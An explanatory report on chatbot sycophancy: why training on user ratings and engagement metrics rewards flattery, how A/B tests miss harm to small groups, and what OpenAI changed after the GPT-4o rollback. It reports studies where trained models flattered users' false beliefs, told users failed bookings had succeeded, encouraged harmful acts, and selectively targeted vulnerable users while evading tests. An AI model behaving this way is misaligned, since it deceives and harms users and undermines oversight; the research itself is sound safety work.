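Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim tends to prefer the answer that endorses it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. Thumbs-up clicks in a consumer chatbot always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, but that comparison was not designed to test it.

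The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by writing prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, drawing more answers made the chosen ones more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. But the prompts were factual questions with a wrong answer inserted, which are easier to score than the personal conversations that caused trouble in April 2025.

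#### A proposed correction

The remedy that follows from the theory is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to cancel the difference between the average multipliers. In the invented case with multipliers of 1.5 and 1, and with β equal to 1, the penalty is ln 1.5, about 0.41, and it returns the model to agreeing 20 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising above its old level, this one changes the trained model least.

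They haven't trained a model with this correction, and it would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. The detector would have to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement, and training against it would reward the model for endorsements the detector misses. The correction only prevents flattery from increasing, so a model that was flattering before reinforcement learning would stay that way.

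Another option is to replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written rules, but those rules can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a model to write a grading rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

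The team then trained a small model on each rubric and another on an opposite rubric that played the value down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows how a badly worded rubric can cause sycophancy but not how often developers write one.

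### Training on simulated users

The best-known warning about training on users' ratings came five months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played users in conversations involving therapy, travel booking, advice on risky actions and politics.

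Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model began to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that their trip was booked, because users gave a thumbs-down when it reported the error.

In a second experiment, only some of the simulated therapy users rewarded bad advice. Even when they were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged their bad ideas, while giving everyone else sensible answers. Those backgrounds suggested someone gullible or overdependent, but the model also learned to target these users when their backgrounds contained no such hint.

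The obvious defences worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training total, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead subtly tried to talk users out of travelling. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change, and none for the model that targeted 2 per cent of users.

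The experiment involved no real people, so it shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much of the feedback to a real chatbot is exploitable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* later offered some support for the finding by reporting reward hacking with real users, though it was much milder. Its developer checked for side effects by reading a selection of answers, which could easily miss behaviour that affected one user in fifty.

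Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models adapt their agreement to the person they're talking to. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average compared with the message alone. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, whereas somebody else's profile had little effect. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, and with 14 per cent of those from users who welcomed it. These results don't show the effects of training on clicks, but a model that already responds to such cues has less to learn before it can target people. The profile result also fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes makes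 sycophancy worse.

### Sycophancy without ratings

A developer can cause much the same problem while only trying to make a model sound nicer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and had a language model make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using ratings or rewards.

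On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When the user said they were sad, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 on plain questions.

The researchers also retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which rules out extra training alone as the cause. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it could still raise errors by up to 14 points when the question included a false belief. That is relevant to changes such as OpenAI's January 2026 edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, although a more conversational tone isn't necessarily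 as warm as the one in the experiment.

The warmer models did as well as before on almost all tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer relying on checks like those OpenAI used in April 2025 would probably have approved the models.

Two recent investigations disagree about when in training sycophancy arises. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, making nine comparisons. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy was already at least 92 per cent as high as it would be after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times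 as many examples as preference training, including the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal patterns for sycophancy.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a very different result for OLMo 3, one of the same three models. When the user objected to a correct answer, OLMo 3 abandoned it 12 per cent of the time after the imitation stage and 32 per cent of the time after preference training.

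The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues also found that OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after preference training, but by only 2 to 4 points on each of their three tests. Their test of whether the model gives way to objections used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in about 60 per cent of the time before preference training. A gentler test may leave more room for a difference to show. Both teams also tested Tülu 3 and found that its developer's preference training made it slightly less likely to give way to objections.

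Blank and colleagues also found that a model can learn to give way to users from preference data that doesn't favour agreement. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way to an objection. OLMo 3 learned this tendency even though the preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 6.4 per cent. When the researchers swapped the labels in those pairs and retrained the model, it gave way only 0.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made no difference. The theory of Shapira and colleagues starts from raters who favour agreement, so it doesn't explain this case. A developer could also read all the data without finding a problem.

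None of these models had trained on consumers' clicks, and all were far smaller than GPT-4o, so the results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of the flattery in the April update. They offer a possible reason why the version before it was already too flattering. Because OpenAI's imitation stage includes answers from existing models, a new model can pick up flattery from an older one. Yang and colleagues point out that this complicates their own conclusion, since much of the imitation data came from large commercial models that had already been through preference training. People's ratings may have introduced the bias into those earlier models, and the new models may then have learned it by imitation.

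### What a sycophancy test should measure

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. Before such a test can block a launch, the developer has to decide which answers count as sycophantic, and researchers disagree about this.

Some widely used tests for social sycophancy check whether a model validates the user's feelings, gives indirect advice or accepts the user's framing of a situation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that these behaviors are also features of receptiveness, the ability to engage thoughtfully with a view one doesn't share. For example, "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" validates the user's feelings and still disagrees.

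They tested the argument on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-ranked reply to each post had blamed the writer. Among replies that blamed the writer, sycophancy scores correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. The team then had a language model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict, which stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases. The rewritten replies scored as much more sycophantic, although they still blamed the writer.

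In an experiment, 200 people rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the writer would be more likely to listen. People who thought the writer was in the wrong responded the same way, so they weren't just taking the writer's side. Chatbot-written replies, which were already more receptive, improved by only 0.13 points.

A developer that blocked launches on these scores could therefore hold back a model for being tactful, or make its model brusque to pass the test. The objection also applies to the research on training. One of the tests used by Yang and colleagues counts validation and indirectness. Both jumped during the imitation stage, and some of that jump may be ordinary politeness. The objection is weaker against a test that counts wrong answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, or abandoned correct ones, as Blank and colleagues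 did.

Manner and judgement are related. When Isley and colleagues told two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to be more receptive, the models' verdicts moved in the user's favour, much as the warmth experiment would suggest. But when each model first wrote its answer and then revised only the wording, it became more receptive and its verdicts hardly changed.

To detect these changes, the team described the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once neutrally in the third person, and checked whether the model blamed the user less in the first version. A developer could run this test on personal advice, which often has no correct answer to compare with, and block a launch if the model fails. The test covers only one way a model can defer to people, and Isley and colleagues tried it only on moral conflicts. A fuller set of tests would include users who object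 to correct answers and upset users who state false beliefs.

A good test should also penalise excessive criticism, because otherwise a model that condemned everyone would never count as sycophantic. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, measured both errors when they tested a training method meant to reduce flattery. The method has a model simulate the other people affected by its advice and trains it to prefer answers that none of them would find unacceptable. In conflicts where Reddit had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the method cut how often models sided with the writer from 75 to 34 per cent. The researchers also counted how often models blamed writers whom Reddit had cleared, and how often models blamed both sides of a quarrel when each gave its own account.

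Even a well-designed test can miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced, because its result is usually an average. Suppose an update makes a chatbot endorse harmful plans in nine out of ten conversations with 2 per cent of its users, but doesn't change its behaviour with anyone else. The average would rise by at most 1.8 percentage points. On a test with 500 prompts, where the previous version scored 40 per cent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. To detect the change, the developer would have to test the model separately on conversations that include the kind of profile or history that would let it recognise vulnerable users.

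## What A/B tests and engagement metrics detect and miss

In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test favoured HH and helped persuade the company to launch it, although A/B tests ought to be better at catching unexpected faults than tests on prepared prompts. Prepared prompts can only reveal faults that the test's designers thought to look for, while an A/B test gives the new version to real users with problems of their own.

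### How an A/B test compares two versions

The strength of an A/B test is that it assigns users to versions at random. Both groups then contain about the same mix of students, programmers and lonely people, so any difference in their behaviour comes from either the version or chance. If OpenAI let people choose the new version instead, the enthusiasts who signed up might rate anything new highly.

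Statistics can limit the role of chance. Analysts commonly use a 5 per cent significance level, which means that a test of two identical versions would report a difference only one time in 20. They also try to recruit enough users for 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone comes back the next day, each group needs approximately

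n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. To detect a rise in the next-day return rate from 40 to 41 per cent, a company needs about 38,000 users per group, which is easy for a service as big as ChatGPT.

Each measure OpenAI compares in its A/B tests has a weakness. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from people who bother to click. A side-by-side choice records only which answer someone preferred at that moment. Patterns of use cover everyone, but they show what people did and not why. OpenAI's account of the April launch includes no formula for weighing these results against each other or against the testers' doubts.

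OpenAI later concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. Adding more users would not have fixed this, because none of the three measures can distinguish an answer someone liked for being right from one they liked for being flattering.

### Return visits as a target

Return visits are easier to collect than ratings because a company can count them the next day, for every user, without asking anyone. They also matter commercially, since people who stop opening ChatGPT are unlikely to keep paying for it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI has since bought the audience measurement firm it hired to track usage, and in late 2025 it set staff a target for growth in daily users.

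Some employees had worried about this kind of goal years earlier. In 2020, people were becoming attached to chatbot companions on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes experiments that explicitly optimized companion chatbots for engagement on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on past conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after an answer, another whether the user would accept the answer without pressing the button for a new one, and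 a third whether both would happen. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each message and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

The developer tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
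|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations did the least to bring people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, similarly found that users who had very long sessions had fewer of them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it also watches whether they return. Return visits differ from conversation length, and a developer that maximised length might well lose return visits, but both are engagement metrics.

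Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new answers, star ratings and return visits, but not users' wellbeing. A user who stayed up until three every morning talking to a fictional partner would have raised the engagement scores. Engagement also depended on speed as well as the quality of the answers. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent, so a version could win a test partly by being faster.

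*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on the same app, in which three small models took turns at random within a conversation. Users spent more time with this mixture than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The researchers acknowledged that retention, the share of users who come back, "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". But the alternative they chose, the average time each visitor spent on the app, is also a measure of engagement.

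### Harm to a small group

An average can look good while a few users get much worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, about 560,000 out of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update released to everyone raised that share to 0.08 per cent, another 80,000 people would show such signs each week.

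The formula for comparing two rates gives the size of test that OpenAI would need to notice:

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.0007 × 0.9993 + 0.0008 × 0.9992 ≈ 0.0015

(p₂ − p₁)² = 0.0001² = 0.00000001

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.00000001 ≈ 1.2 million

Each group needs about 1.2 million users, roughly 30 times as many as for the one-point rise in return visits. In a test with 38,000 users per group, the company could expect about 27 people with such signs on the old version and 30 on the new one, a difference that chance alone often produces.

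A company with 800 million users can find 2.4 million for an A/B test, but recognising which of them show signs of psychosis or mania is harder. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If software that scans conversations catches 80 per cent of the users who show these signs and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, most of its flags will be false alarms, and the A/B test will need about 3.9 million users per group instead of 1.2 million.

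Signs of psychosis are also a poor measure of what the chatbot did, because some users would be ill anyway. Checking how the chatbot answers users who show these signs would be more informative. If an update raised the share of them who received a dangerous answer from 30 to 40 per cent, OpenAI could detect the change with about 350 of these users in each group. But if 0.07 per cent of users show such signs, OpenAI would have to give each version to half a million people to find that many. Partly because such conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on prepared conversations that it picked for their difficulty.

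An average can also obscure milder problems. According to a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

OpenAI had evidence of this problem before it launched HH. In March 2025, its researchers and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations. It also surveyed 4,076 users of the voice mode, including 1,743 who had been among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day. Most people used the chatbot in neutral or practical ways, while a small number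 accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, warned that the impact of emotional use "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". It recommended studying particular groups of users as well as the whole platform. A month later, OpenAI launched HH with the support of aggregate figures from its A/B test.

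Averages can make harm look like success. Suppose an update makes 1 per cent of users so dependent on the chatbot that their next-day return rate rises from 40 to 90 per cent, while everyone else's stays the same. The company would record the resulting half-point rise in the overall return rate as an improvement.

### When users prefer the harmful version

Larger samples and better classifiers don't solve the problem if most users prefer the harmful version. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people.

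In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed some participants' actions about as often as commercial models do, and disapproved of the other participants' actions.

| Outcome | Effect of endorsement, compared with disapproval | Would OpenAI's named A/B measures cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | Yes, through ratings and preferences |
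| Intention to use the chatbot again | +13% | Yes, through return visits |
| Belief that one had been in the right | +25% | No |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | No |

A company that saw only the first two results would launch the sycophantic version. It would also miss the harm to the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and may not use the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants had written to the other person. Of the participants who had received disapproving answers, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing ones.

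Participants in these experiments stated an intention to return, which is weaker evidence than an actual visit. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval helping participants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective than users of the neutral one.

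The same team also had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged the user. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that uses this kind of result to pick one default gives the majority's favourite to everyone, including the 45 per cent who preferred a different chatbot.

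User preferences can also fail to reflect a change that improves safety. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the feature. This made it easy to launch, since it didn't make ChatGPT less popular. But if a later update broke the feature, preference data would probably not reveal the problem.

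Usage data can miss harm that happens outside the product. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication and they are hospitalized, the data may show only that they stopped logging in. The conversation might reveal more, but OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of distress when it tested HH, so it could not compare the two versions on that measure.

### Effects that take weeks to appear

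OpenAI was updating GPT-4o too often to follow each version's users for many months before releasing the next. Longer studies suggest that some of the effects a short test misses take time to develop, while others appear early but go unnoticed because nobody asks about them.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the second study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People averaged a little over five minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

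Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Phang, who worked on both studies, called the results "correlations from a preliminary study" in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether changes across all the participants came from ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays.

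The randomized part of the trial gives some reason to doubt that engagement is harmful in itself. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. Yet among people who spent similar amounts of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This comparison is less reliable than a purely randomized one because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, treating every increase in use as a warning sign would have meant judging the engaging voice harmful without good evidence.

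In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots ran on the same GPT-4o model, and the researchers changed their behaviour mainly through instructions, much as a company can with a system prompt.

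By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot group was also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse, so those measures alone would not have revealed these differences. The social satisfaction result is less secure than the advice result because it came from an exploratory measure.

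The shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot appeared early in the trial and persisted. Even a one-week A/B test might have detected it if the company had included a suitable question.

Such a survey wouldn't have to be large either. To compare average scores, each group needs about n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. The fall in social satisfaction had a d of 0.2, which gives about 390 people per group. A survey of fewer than a thousand users could detect an effect that millions of thumbs-up clicks wouldn't reveal, and the company could use the average score as a guardrail metric. Detecting a change in the rate of rare crises would still require an enormous sample.

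### Usefulness or dependence

OpenAI responds to criticism of return visits by saying that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. It told the New York Times that its aim is "healthy engagement", and it says it doesn't try to hold people's attention. It also continues to present usage as a sign of success, reporting in a post about its business that daily and weekly user numbers were still setting records.

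High return rates can reflect either usefulness or dependence. Someone who opens a dictionary every day isn't addicted to it, and a chatbot that kept giving bad answers about tax or cooking would lose users. But a person who opens ChatGPT every evening to revise for a nursing exam has the same return rate as one who opens it every evening for reassurance that their partner is in the wrong.

Users' own accounts suggest that engagement can reflect either support or dependence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation sought affirming answers and found them supportive. Others described becoming dependent on the chatbot's validation, and a few compared it to addiction. A rough keyword count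 linked about 1.4 per cent of the discussion to addiction, but people who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, so this doesn't show how common dependence is.

OpenAI defines unhealthy engagement by signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show potentially heightened attachment, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. The definition is sensible, but much of what it covers happens away from the chatbot, so a transcript may not show, for example, that a user has stopped seeing friends.

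Follow-up questions would help fill that gap. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. A company could ask a sample of users a week later whether they followed the chatbot's advice, how it turned out and whether they regretted it. Answers would arrive slowly and many people wouldn't reply, which helps explain why developers prefer to measure clicks. Anderson and colleagues also point out that retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the product less.

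Another approach is to see what happens when people use the chatbot less. Fang and colleagues' measure of dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot. A company could go further by recruiting heavy users willing to cut back, asking a random half to do so for two weeks, and following both halves. If the chatbot had mainly been useful, those who cut back should make slower progress with their work or studies. If they had been dependent on it, they might miss it at first but then sleep better or see more of their friends. Such a trial would need safeguards, because some people rely on the chatbot for support they can't easily replace.

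The most direct evidence for deciding whether to launch an update would come from measuring users' reported progress and regret in the A/B test itself. If a new version brings people back because it is more useful, its users should report more progress and no more regret than users of the old version. If return visits rise while those outcomes stay flat or worsen, the company can no longer cite the extra visits as evidence of usefulness.

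Even without a survey, OpenAI could check which users accounted for an increase in return visits. A small increase among millions of people with practical questions would fit its explanation better than a large increase among a few who spend hours each night in personal conversations. The company has not published the size of the increase for HH or which users accounted for it.

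## What OpenAI changed afterwards, and whether it held

OpenAI ended its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o failure with a list of changes to how it would review and announce updates. Five of them are specific enough to check against the company's record up to late 2026.

| Promise of May 2025 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems, such as a flattering personality, can block a launch | Impossible to tell | OpenAI has not identified a launch it stopped for this reason |
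| Testers' impressions and rough measurements can outweigh good A/B results | Impossible to tell | No such case is public, and in August 2026 OpenAI launched an update despite a worse self-harm score |
| Sycophancy tests become part of the release process | Partly kept | OpenAI reported sycophancy results for GPT-5, but not in its safety results for two later updates |
| Some updates go to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase | Impossible to tell | The release notes mention trials of features, but no alpha phase for a default chat model |
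| OpenAI announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly kept | It announces many small updates but rarely lists limitations |

OpenAI planned the alpha phase only "in some cases". It committed more firmly to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept this commitment. A company has little reason to disclose that it stopped an update, so the public record might not show whether OpenAI has cancelled any flattering versions since May 2025.

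### Announcements of small updates

The promise to announce even subtle updates is easier to check, because OpenAI keeps dated release notes. In February 2026 the company announced one such update, a change to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant that Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

OpenAI had not always recorded its model changes. The o4-mini version it withdrew in June 2025, about a month after the promise, had no launch entry, and OpenAI took 25 days to record the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking times. But the o4-mini case shows that monitoring had improved. OpenAI withdrew that version because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content, whereas in April 2025 users had begun complaining about HH right away.

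OpenAI's release notes mostly omit the known limitations it promised to list. Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced at least seven changes to how its main chat models talk to people, and none of those seven entries lists a known limitation. The company could have written something like its June 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode, which warned that the new voice might vary unexpectedly in pitch and occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. A tendency to agree too readily is harder to describe than a strange noise, but that kind of problem is what led OpenAI to make the promise.

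The model release notes are also incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card, compares new models with a "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update", but the notes have no entry for June 2026. That name may refer to an update that OpenAI announced on 28 May. The notes also omit the August 2026 update, which OpenAI announced in a blog post and the card. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI hid an update, but anyone reconstructing ChatGPT's history has to consult several sources.

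### The update of 3 October 2025

OpenAI's best example of a useful update came on 3 October, five months after the GPT-4o rollback. The company changed GPT-5 Instant, the version of its default model that answers without lengthy reasoning, to respond better to people in distress. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI trained the model to recognise signs of a crisis, calm the conversation and point people towards help outside ChatGPT.

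The update also made that help faster. OpenAI had been sending conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models. It now judged GPT-5 Instant just as good at handling them and began sending many there instead.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. It also compares the new version with the 15 August version on sets of difficult prompts. Another language model graded the answers, and each score is the share that stayed within OpenAI's rules.

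| Subject of the test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Possible delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Intention to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The two largest gains are on tests that did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version. The company later ran them on that version and found that it broke the rules in nearly three-quarters of the difficult cases involving delusions or mania. OpenAI had launched this default model more than three months after promising better tests, without a standard test for one of the most serious problems its users had reported.

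The size of the gains is less certain, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random fifth of prompts, and a developer builds a test only from the prompts that the first model failed. If the first model repeats its mistakes, it will score zero, while the second will score about 80 per cent. This kind of selection could explain some of the improvement between August and October, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much.

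The addendum also doesn't give the starting rate for the reported cut of 65 to 80 per cent, so it's unclear how often such conversations still go wrong. If 10 in every 100 relevant conversations went wrong before the update, 2 to 3.5 still would, but if the starting rate was 1 in 100, the remaining rate would be a tenth of that. OpenAI warns that the test scores don't represent error rates in ordinary use, so they can't be used as the starting rate.

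Outside evaluations support the broader claim that ChatGPT had become safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. These evaluations compared GPT-5 with an older model, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the October update.

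OpenAI announced the update on the day it began deploying it, but didn't publish the addendum until 27 October, 24 days later. In the meantime, users knew that the model had changed but couldn't see the test results or the side effects. One side effect was a slight loss of factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 per cent. OpenAI had said it would include known limitations of this kind in its announcements.

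OpenAI had promised system cards only for big launches, so the delay did not break a promise to publish one. On the day it published the addendum, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec with guidance on delusions and mania and a section on supporting people's relationships outside ChatGPT. The model trained to handle such conversations had been in use for more than three weeks before the public could read the new guidance. In a second brief, Georgetown Law (2025) argued that OpenAI's account of this work still left questions for parents, policymakers and mental health professionals.

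If OpenAI had held back the update until the full addendum was ready, the hundreds of thousands of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week would have spent another 24 days with a model that handled such conversations worse. A rule that delays every update will also delay urgent fixes. But OpenAI could have published the main scores on 3 October without waiting for the addendum, and a short summary would have taken little time if the results were ready.

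The work also had a lasting effect on testing. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI made the handling of emotional reliance a standard expectation for future models. OpenAI's August 2026 system card includes tests of emotional reliance and mental health.

### Pressure for a warmer chatbot

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within a week, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

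Subscribers could return to GPT-4o, which was more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measure. In the company's targeted tests, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so less than 6 per cent of the time, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report on OpenAI's work against sycophancy.

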